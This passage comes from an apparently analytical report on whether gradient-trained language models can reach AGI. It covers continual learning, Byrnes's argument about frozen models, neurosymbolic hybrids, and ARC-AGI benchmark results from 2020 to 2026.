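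The complaint about learning during life is harder to answer. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his former student Javed base it on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to adjust it to the part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients and colleagues want, which no training set could have included.

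Sutton also applies his "bitter lesson" to language models. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge keep relying on it. AlphaGo first studied human games, and AlphaZero, which didn't, later replaced it.

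That second approach is unusually easy in Go. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so AlphaZero had useful feedback from its first game. A network that writes random tokens would almost never get any, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is one in 10^50. Pretraining on text supplies the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. Sutton's history of AI doesn't include a comparable case where researchers managed without them.

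### The era of experience

Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that data from agents' own interactions would eventually dwarf the human data used in the systems of the time. They expected future agents to differ from the chatbots of 2025 in four ways.

- An agent would live in one long stream of experience. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice.
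- It would act on the world through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Its rewards would come from consequences. A person who judges a cake recipe by reading it can only apply existing taste, while a person who eats the cake can report something new.
- It would plan and reason in whatever form worked best, which need not be human language.

One argument for the last point is historical. An agent trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments, so an agent that only imitates people would keep their mistakes.

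DeepMind's AlphaProof is their main example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But because it started from human proofs, it also supports the sequence that Sutton distrusts.

Silver and Sutton's paper is more favorable to language models than Sutton's interviews are. They wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and they cited DeepSeek's reasoning model as a sign that the change had begun. In a footnote, they said that an agent may adapt by changing its weights or by using feedback in its context. By that definition, a language model that kept notes and got better at a job over several months would be learning from experience. They also admitted that earlier reinforcement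 learning agents had succeeded in simulators with clear rewards but had never carried that success over to open-ended problems in the real world.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver has since taken a stricter position. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and Fortune (2026) reported that many people had long seen him as one of the most dogmatic believers that reinforcement learning is the only way to surpass human knowledge. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs for itself, with no pretraining. The Decoder quotes Silver as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence".

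Investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026, at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, calls this the largest seed round ever in Europe. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II. The team's record in games is excellent, but it doesn't show how a superlearner would get its first useful feedback in law or biology. If the plan works, and the networks learn by gradient descent, the broad claim will be true. It would still be unclear whether language models could also have reached general AI.

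Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July to start a company that he and Javed call Oak Lab. Its goal is to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the target of a trillion weights on 20 watts is impossible with current hardware, because storing the weights alone would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects better chips and algorithms to make it possible in five to ten years.

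### How much RLVR already supplies

Sutton's complaints about goals and feedback apply much better to a base model than to a current one. Patel pointed out that a model with a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton conceded that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics is more like ordinary planning because the rules are known, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it.

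RLVR now lets models learn from some of the results of their actions. A coding agent runs its program and sees the result, and a simulator can check whether a robot put the cup on the shelf. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve faster than others also fits Silver and Sutton's forecast, although developers produced much of that gain by training language models.

Many of the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose are slow and noisy. A language tutor that learns from one exam a month gets 12 rewards a year, while DeepSeek's model got 16 for every question. A student's improvement may also have nothing to do with the tutor. RLVR works best where a program can check the answer in seconds, and nobody has shown that it works as well when the reward takes months to arrive.

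The other gap is that reinforcement learning stops when the model is released. An agent that discovers a fault in a company's software can avoid it for the rest of the task, but unless it leaves a note, the next copy will have to rediscover the fault.

Javed made a related objection to artificial training data, which is that human expertise limits the process because someone has to decide which data are worth generating. His example was a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. The interviewer at Sequoia Capital answered that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators when they didn't match real roads. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators so they could correct the errors themselves.

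### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, puts more weight on how poorly models apply what they learn. In a November 2025 interview, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said a new age of research was starting. He thought increasing scale a hundredfold would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

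Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only with far more practice. This would explain why a model can win programming contests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

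Sutton agrees that networks generalise poorly, and he blames the training method. He told Patel that gradient descent makes a network solve the problems it has seen, and that nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that also works on others. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. If he is right, every network trained by gradient descent has this problem, which threatens the broad claim as well. But his claim is too strong. Networks with enough weights to memorise their training data often do well on new data, so something in the combination of architecture, data and gradient descent favours solutions that generalise, even if theorists can't fully explain it.

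The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came after Sutskever's interview and went well beyond contest problems. They can't settle his point, because mathematics is where models have had the most practice. He would have predicted the slower progress on work without an answer key. He didn't say in public what the missing idea was, and the phrase "age of research" could mean a better way to train language models or something that replaces them.

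### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Byrnes argued more precisely in March 2026 that a network can't learn by imitation how to keep learning as AlphaZero does over a million games, or as a person does over 20 years in a career. Both build new concepts on earlier ones and store the results by changing weights or connections. He says no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

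Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict another network's moves as that network learns the Atari game Breakout. The other network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps of reinforcement learning. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. It may copy the moves in its training data very well. But to imitate the other network's next ten million moves, it would have to keep improving until it played better than anything in that data, which Byrnes thinks it wouldn't do.

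His reason is that the two networks change in different ways. Software alters the player's weights repeatedly, and each change builds on the last. The frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs, find the player's learning algorithm and run it. But a transformer is limited to what it can do in a forward pass, one run through its layers.

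A forward pass also has a fixed number of serial steps, about 100 per token for a transformer with 100 layers, however long the context is. Results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so when the transformer processes a new token, its fourth layer can't use anything its seventh layer computed for an earlier token. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates, and so perhaps a minute of human learning, but he doesn't think they can imitate years of it.

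Since 2022 some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of other agents, hoping the models would pick up the learning process itself. An easy check, Byrnes suggests, is to end the history before the teacher agent has mastered the task and see whether the transformer goes on to do better than the teacher ever did. A commenter offered one paper as a counterexample, then agreed that its graph couldn't show this, because the transformer had probably also seen the teacher's later, better play. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. It saw 50 steps and kept applying the rule correctly up to the 100th. The rule needs only a few running totals, so the result is little evidence about imitating a large network.

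Some commenters accepted the argument but thought it applied only to transformers. A network that carried a large, changing internal state from one token to the next could have the serial depth that a transformer lacks. If they are right, the argument would not refute the narrow claim, which requires pretraining on text but not a transformer. Byrnes agrees that such a network could exist, but doubts that anyone could train it or afford to run it.

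He says his conclusion doesn't by itself show that language models can't reach superintelligence, although he has other reasons to believe they can't. He thinks training by RLVR has the same limit as imitation, because the weights are frozen after both.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's main illustration is a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text and train a language model from scratch. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

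Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader needs to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. The model has to work all this out in one forward pass, well enough to write a useful first token. For the second token, it starts again with the same weights and a text that is one token longer. A student would also struggle with the same books on the first day, but her brain would change as she studied, and after a few weeks she would read the same sentences easily.

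Whether this works depends on how many layers the model needs to grasp each new concept and how many concepts are in the chain. Nobody has measured either number, but suppose the model needs three layers for a new concept once it has grasped the ones underneath. With 96 layers, it could get through a chain of 32 concepts in one pass. That would be enough if the chain up to eigenvectors has 10 concepts, but not if it has 50.

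Commenters replied that the model can write its reasoning down. Each token it writes depends on the last layer's results, and the first layer reads that token, so results from late layers get back to early ones. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain is a million steps. The model might work out that a matrix represents a transformation of space, write a short explanation, and use it whenever the word "matrix" comes up again.

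Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The books already contain good explanations, and the model will be no better trained to understand its own. In his view, no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass, not even the notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the 19th century.

One commenter thought reinforcement learning might overcome this by teaching a model to write notes that suit its early layers, to try several explanations, and to notice when one hasn't worked. The process could be slow and messy, as human progress in linear algebra was.

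Byrnes grants that a model with a scratchpad can in principle carry out any computation, so the dispute is about how much computation it needs. Suppose every definition contains three unfamiliar terms, and the model has to write out the meaning of each one every time. Going five levels down takes 243 definitions at the bottom level, and ten levels takes about 59,000. A person avoids this because she can use a concept she has learned without going back through its definition. A model could avoid it too if its notes worked like that, but Byrnes says they can't unless the weights change.

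As indirect evidence, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worse in unusual private codebases where many unfamiliar parts depend on one another. Both facts fit his theory, but they would also be true if learning from context worked and was merely less efficient. GPT-6 Astra's performance in ARC-AGI-3 counts a little against his theory. The model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in its own notation, but those rules are much shallower than linear algebra.

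AGI may not need this ability in full. As defined here, AGI has to do most cognitive work, and most people never have to master a field that no book covers. One of Byrnes's critics made the same point about AI research, whose basic concepts are already in the training data. But many jobs require months of learning about one organisation, and a weaker version of Byrnes's argument applies to those jobs.

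### Ways to keep a language model learning

The simplest way to let a language model learn after release is to keep running gradient descent on new data. A long-known problem with this is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on earlier ones. For example, a tiny network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to output 5 for the input (1, 0), with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0. It must now learn to output 1 for the input (1, 1), for which it currently outputs 5. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. The output for the new input is now correct, but the output for the old input has fallen from 5 to 3. If the new input had been (0, 1), only w₂ would have changed, and the output for the old input would have stayed at 5.

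Large networks have more room to keep tasks apart in this way. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that wider networks forget less, and that pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. Language models go through several very different stages of training, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The essay describes cumulative learning as a bigger weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models don't yet do this reliably.

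**Notes and memory files** let a model use earlier experience without changing its weights. They already help. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better in robot tests when it had a record of its earlier actions. Developers could also train a model to write and use notes by giving it two related tasks in a row, letting it pass notes from the first to the second, and rewarding success on both. The context window still limits how much the model can use at once.

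**Periodic retraining** updates the weights between releases. The coding company Cursor does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, by rewarding suggestions that users accept. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted 28% more of those it made. Javed counts this as continual learning but told Sequoia Capital that it is inefficient, because it pools data from many users and can't teach one person's copy something specific.

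**Training on self-written study material** is meant to help a model learn what a document says. MIT researchers tested this in 2025 with a system called SEAL, asking a model questions about passages it could no longer see. The model got 32.7% right before any training and only 33.5% after training on the passages alone. When it also trained on implications of each passage that it had written itself, in a style it had learned through reinforcement learning, it got 47.0%. But as it learned more passages one after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

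**Test-time training** changes some of a model's weights while it processes text. In a version from late 2025, a model with 3 billion weights used long contexts about as well as a standard transformer when predicting text, and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one specific detail in a long text, so it seems to have lost details while keeping the general meaning.

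**Doc-to-LoRA**, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, skips the gradient steps. A second network reads a document and produces a small set of weight changes, called a LoRA adapter, for the language model. The adapter is small because it is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, two matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The system was almost perfectly accurate at finding a fact hidden in texts more than four times as long as the model's context window. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning because recalling a fact isn't the same as building a new concept, and the published test is consistent with his view.

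**Continual backprop** changes the learning rule. Ordinary networks can forget what they knew and also lose the ability to learn. In an experiment that Sutton and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, a network learned to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Continual backprop prevented the decline by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Sutton also wants a separate learning rate for every weight, so that most weights barely change when the network learns something new. Javed thinks these algorithms would work for language models, but only if developers trained a new model with them from the beginning.

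None of these results comes close to years of cumulative learning, but they are enough to judge which claim each method would support if it turned out to be what general AI still needed.

| Method | What changes after release | What its success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Only the text in the context | The strict narrow claim |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, by the usual methods | The strict narrow claim |
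| Self-written study material | The weights, by the usual methods but more often | The strict narrow claim, if no new cure for forgetting was necessary |
| Test-time training or Doc-to-LoRA | Some weights or an adapter, by a procedure the system has learned | The loose narrow claim |
| Continual backprop from the first day of training | All the weights, by an extended learning rule | Only the broad claim |
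| A superlearner without pretraining | All the weights, through experience alone | Only the broad claim |

The entry for continual backprop is the most debatable. The algorithm adds random new units that don't come from any gradient, but nearly all the learning still happens through gradient descent, so it extends the basic method without replacing it.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval and retraining will be enough, or whether AI needs to learn on every timescale at once, as brains do, with no sharp line between context and weights. It points out that practical problems, such as the cost of updating a separate model for every user, often hold the existing methods back more than any failure of the methods themselves.

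### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects the real solution to be a different kind of learning algorithm. He thinks the human cortex is more or less uniform and starts out nearly random. In his view, it learns within a lifetime by a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. The same brain design produced farming, science and rockets without modification, so he concludes that the core of intelligence is fairly simple. An AI with this algorithm would start from scratch, like AlphaZero, and would not imitate text as a language model does. Deaf children in Nicaragua even created a language when they had none to copy. He guesses that a human-level system could run, and even train, on something like one gaming graphics card.

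Critics doubt that the cortex holds such a secret. Several architectures now perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests to some that the learning algorithm matters less than scale. One critic who has worked on models of the brain thinks the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer, and that language models lack equivalents of the rest of the brain, including the parts that handle reward and action. On that view, AGI might be a language model with some additions.

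People also ask why nobody has found the algorithm if it is so simple. Byrnes answered in 2025 that a simple idea can be very hard to find, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This fits his point that an important result can take a long time to find, but it makes him less certain to be right that language models would be no more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI.

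Brain-like AGI would not make the narrow claim true, even if language models helped to invent it. Whether it made the broad claim true would depend on its learning rule. Byrnes has said that the most likely route lies outside deep learning, but he also expects continual learning to be ordinary machine learning code, with gradient steps, temporal difference updates or something else. If the system trained a many-layered network by gradient descent, the broad claim would be true, and Byrnes would have been wrong only in not calling it deep learning. If, like Monty, it changed its connections by local rules that never estimate a gradient, and no gradient-trained network could match it, both claims would be false.

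## Hybrids of neural networks with symbols and program search

Byrnes would replace today's learning algorithm, while Gary Marcus and François Chollet would combine neural networks with explicit symbols or program search. Researchers call such hybrids neurosymbolic. They are hard to classify because leading language models already write and run programs and use proof checkers, so people on both sides can cite the same system as evidence.

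### Marcus's case for variables

Marcus thinks the mind uses rules that hold for every value of a variable, and that ordinary networks don't learn such rules reliably. In an example he has used since the 1990s, a network learns to copy binary numbers such as 1010. All the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. People who see these examples assume that the rule is to copy the input, so they answer 1111 when given 1111, while a simple network outputs 1110.

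Gradient descent explains the mistake. Suppose each output digit has its own weights, and w connects the last input digit, x, to the last output digit. If the loss is the squared error, then

gradient for w = 2 × (output − target) × x

The input x is 0 in every training example, so the gradient is 0 and w never changes. The network can get a perfect training score by always ending its answer with 0. Marcus concludes that a general intelligence needs variables, which can hold any value, and operations such as "copy x", which work on whatever the variable holds.

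A network in which all four positions share one weight, as in a convolutional network, avoids the mistake. The first three digits train that weight to 1, so the network copies the last digit correctly too. Engineers have to build in the sharing, but the network still learns by gradient descent. The example is therefore evidence against some architectures but not against the broad claim.

Marcus's wider complaint is that neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, a situation researchers call distribution shift. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), he called this their core weakness and cited an Apple paper as evidence that reasoning models still had it. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a 2022 reply to Scott Alexander, Marcus gave an 80% chance that AI would need to include symbol manipulation, while Alexander gave 34%.

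### Two questions for sorting hybrids

Almost every AI system contains some hand-written software, so its presence alone doesn't settle anything. Two questions are more useful:

1. Which part supplies the ability that the network lacked?
2. Did that part learn by gradient descent?

A language model that calls a calculator to multiply two 12-digit numbers cannot do such arithmetic reliably itself, and the calculator is not a trained system. But the people whose work AGI has to match also use calculators. Deciding what to calculate and what to do with the result is the ability that matters.

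Engineers can often answer the first question by swapping parts. If the same software achieves little with a weaker network, the network supplies much of the ability. If a trained network can replace the hand-written part, that part wasn't essential, and the hybrid's success wouldn't refute the broad claim.

| Design | What the network lacked | What supplies it | Learned by gradient descent? | Where it falls |
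|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes and runs code or proofs | Exact execution and checking | Ordinary tools that the model directs | The tools no, the decisions about using them yes | Narrow claim |
| Network that guides a search over programs or proofs | Long chains of correct steps | The network and the search together | Partly | Disputed |
| Network joined to concepts and rules that software edits outside it | New concepts after training | The explicit concepts and rules | No | Outside both claims |

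*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) defines a language model more broadly than this report does, as any probabilistic function from text to text, so a scaffold that calls a network many times can itself be a language model. This definition makes sense for an engineer choosing what to build. But a purely symbolic program that reads and writes text would also qualify, so the narrow claim would exclude almost nothing.

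### Language models that write their own programs

The Apple paper that Marcus cited tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. A stack of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023. A model can easily make a mistake if it writes out every move, but it can instead write a ten-line program that prints them all. The network then supplies the method, and the interpreter carries it out without error.

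GPT-6 Astra did this when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code and an unfamiliar maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. These programs are fully symbolic, even by Marcus's standard, but a trained network wrote them after it encountered the game.

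Similarly, when a language model writes a proof in Lean, the checker can reject a false step but can't suggest a better one.

AVO is an agent system that manages a model's context, tools and memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on the ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 100% inside AVO, and concluded that system design could bring gains that the model alone didn't. However, the two scores come from different test conditions, so the 70-point gap doesn't cleanly measure what AVO added.

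A simpler change had a similar effect on another model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when the software kept the model's reasoning between moves and compacted long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings. The software gave the model access to its own earlier reasoning, as scaffolds normally do, and added no ideas about the game. AVO would fall outside the narrow claim only if its software did some reasoning that no language model could do.

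### Networks that guide a search

In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps in a proof and estimates which partial proofs are promising. A hand-written tree search selects which partial proofs to explore, and Lean rejects invalid steps. AlphaEvolve (2025) searches over programs. A language model rewrites promising programs, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the software keeps the best for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best earlier method needed 49.

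Newer systems combine search and learning more closely. SOAR, which won second place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, uses a language model to write and improve programs. It then fine-tunes the model on its own searches, so later searches start from better guesses. ARC Prize reported that this raised open-source models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%. Tycho, from July 2026, has a language model delegate the job of building an executable world model for each game. Tycho then tries to prove the world model wrong and uses it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, at a cost of $2,986.

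Some researchers count such systems as deep learning because the search would find almost nothing without the network. A proof, for example, can continue in too many ways to search blindly. Others call them hybrids because the network's first guess is often wrong, and an untrained search algorithm turns many weak guesses into a correct answer. These systems need both the network and the search, so the two questions alone don't settle whether they count as deep learning.

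Replacing hand-written search with something learned would show whether it is necessary, and in olympiad mathematics this has largely happened. AlphaProof, which used a hand-written tree search, reached medal standard in 2024. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. Reinforcement learning had taught them to try an approach, check it and go back. The tree search was evidently useful but not essential for problems of that kind. AlphaEvolve's automatic test is less of an obstacle because it only measures results, but nobody has yet shown that a learned process can do without its population of programs.

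### Unreasonable Labs and the butterfly wing

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, wants to keep part of an AI system's knowledge outside the neural network. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that more data and weights make it denser but always leave small holes. He believes people think with a constantly changing graph of concepts, while a trained model can only recombine what its fixed weights already hold. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with a symbolic procedure. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to develop a system that proposes scientific hypotheses and experiments.

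A concept graph might link "butterfly wing" to "overlapping scales" and "overlapping scales" to "flexible". Software could add a concept or a link without retraining the network. If AGI needed a graph like this, and no network could learn to do the same job, both claims would be false.

The company's early demonstration doesn't show such a need. The company says an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, a rare combination. The system suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and the company says the design worked. Transformer's reporter and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced files for printing something similar. The files looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists had also been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the idea was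 probably in the language model's training data.

A better experiment would give the same language model a set of design problems with and without the graph. The solutions would have to be absent from its training data, and the engineers testing the designs shouldn't know which version produced them. Cao would also have to show that a language model with an ordinary notes file couldn't do as well.

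### Has tool use already proved Marcus right?

In 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because running code made them better. In his 2022 reply to Alexander, he had said he would be vindicated if the field stopped simply scaling language models and used them as one component of a larger architecture, with something like a memory for symbolic propositions that the system could read and write. He added that he would feel particularly vindicated if developers built bridges to traditional symbolic tools.

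Today's agents can keep notes in files and run programs, so they fit much of this description. Marcus deserves more credit than anyone who said in 2020 that a larger transformer trained only on text would be enough. But his description is loose, and a reader commenting on the essay asked whether a transformer with an added memory was already a paradigm shift. Marcus complained that "deep learning based model" was too vague, because it could include a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. "Neurosymbolic" is also too vague if it includes any neural network with a calculator.

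His critics reply that the network learned to use the tools. Reinforcement learning trained it to decide when to run code, what code to write and how to respond to an error. Interpreters have existed for decades, but they only run the programs they are given.

Results from ARC-AGI-3 support this reply. ARC Prize's standard software for the test lets a model carry notes forward and adds very little else. With this software, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Most of that gain must have come from the network. Astra's notes included entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where the variable P holds the player's position. Gradient descent had produced a network that made its own variables, though Marcus may well be right that such problems require them.

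Marcus could answer that a network that has to write its symbols down still can't handle them internally. But people do algebra on paper for the same reason, and the narrow claim allows notes. A system like his own example of an AGI that is half language model and half CYC, a large hand-built collection of facts and rules, would support him more clearly if the CYC half did something that a language model with ordinary tools couldn't do on a similar budget.

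### Stored skill and new skill

Chollet objects to how people measure intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) explains that he proposed in 2019 that the best measure is how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needed 20 practice games and the other needed 10 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, provided neither started with built-in knowledge of the game.

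A language model can therefore have a great many skills and still do badly on this measure. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A model that could do most jobs, but only after lengthy training on each one, would not meet this definition, even though it would meet the definition of AGI as doing most cognitive work at or above human level.

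For several years, results on Chollet's own test supported him. The Decoder reports that even GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. He concluded that scaling up pretraining doesn't by itself produce flexible intelligence. He expected more from test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its state while it works on a new problem.

### How program search solves an ARC task

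The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the format. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the pattern before a change and the other showing it after. The solver has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, but all the rules use basic ideas such as movement and counting. Most people can solve most tasks, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

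Here is a much smaller task than the real ones, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

- 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 2
- 1 1 0 becomes 0 2 2

A program search starts with a list of simple operations and tries combinations of them. "Mirror the row" turns the first input into 0 0 1, which has the wrong colour. "Change blue to red" gives 2 0 0, which has the right colour in the wrong place. "Move everything two cells right, then change blue to red" fits the first pair but turns the second input into 0 0 2. "Mirror the row, then change blue to red" fits both pairs, so the search applies it to the new row. If that row is 1 0 1 1, the answer is 2 2 0 2.

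If each step of a program can use any of 30 operations, there are 900 possible two-step programs and 729 million six-step programs. A neural network can narrow the search by picking three likely operations for each step. That leaves 729 six-step programs to try, and the correct one is among them if the network's picks include the right operation for every step.

The search also needs a way to choose between programs that fit. A program could store the example pairs, but it would be long and useless for a new grid. AlexNot, the solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, looks for the program that compresses the examples best, which favours short programs that leave few errors.

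### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for the first three models, and ARC Prize (2024) gives that year's best competition score. The cost of the 2025 competition winner comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the costs for Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest competition and the November scores with the standard software. A dash marks a score without a comparable cost.

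| Test | Date | System and type | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3, language model | 0% | – |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o, language model | 5% | – |
| | 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
| | December 2024 | o3, reasoning model | 75.7% | Under a $10,000 limit in total |
| | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning model | 92.5% | $2.33 a task |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2, reasoning model | 98.5% | – |
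| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, network with further training during the test | 24.0% | $0.20 a task |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning model | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| | December 2025 | Poetiq, software that refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers | 54% | $30 a task |
| | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning model | 72.1% | $2.74 a task |
| | 2026 | AlexNot, program search without a network | 13.3% on public tasks | $0.000035 a task |
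| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2, reasoning model | 95.8% | – |
| | December 2026 | Fields Model, offline competition entry | 91.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, reasoning model | 0.4% | – |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, reasoning model | 30.2% | – |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, software that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
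| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard software | 81.2% | – |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard software | 70.3% | – |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, software that keeps its reasoning | 100% | – |

Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone did little to raise scores. Scores jumped with models that reason at length before they answer, though o3 had also trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Chollet counts synthesizing chains of thought as test-time adaptation, alongside program synthesis. By that definition the results support his theory, but they came from language models trained by methods the narrow claim includes.

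ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Poetiq's refinement system cost almost 14 times as much per task as Opus 4.5. About six months later, Opus 4.8 beat Poetiq's score without the extra software, at less than a tenth of the price.

The best evidence for hybrids comes from AlexNot. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, and the two systems together scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. They report that the combination did better than either system alone, so the search must have solved some tasks that the network missed. It also cost almost nothing to run. But within the year, four competition teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

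Small networks have done surprisingly well on ARC puzzles without training on language. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It matched the score of a better-known network that has only 7 million weights. Both scored only 7% or 8% on ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on that test's public leaderboard. These systems support the broad claim but not the narrow one, and show that gradient descent can learn some ARC rules without an explicit program search.

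The games in ARC-AGI-3 hide the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. The test comes closest to measuring what Chollet means by intelligence, because it counts the actions a player needs. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, run with the software that keeps its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median member of the public on 96% of levels.

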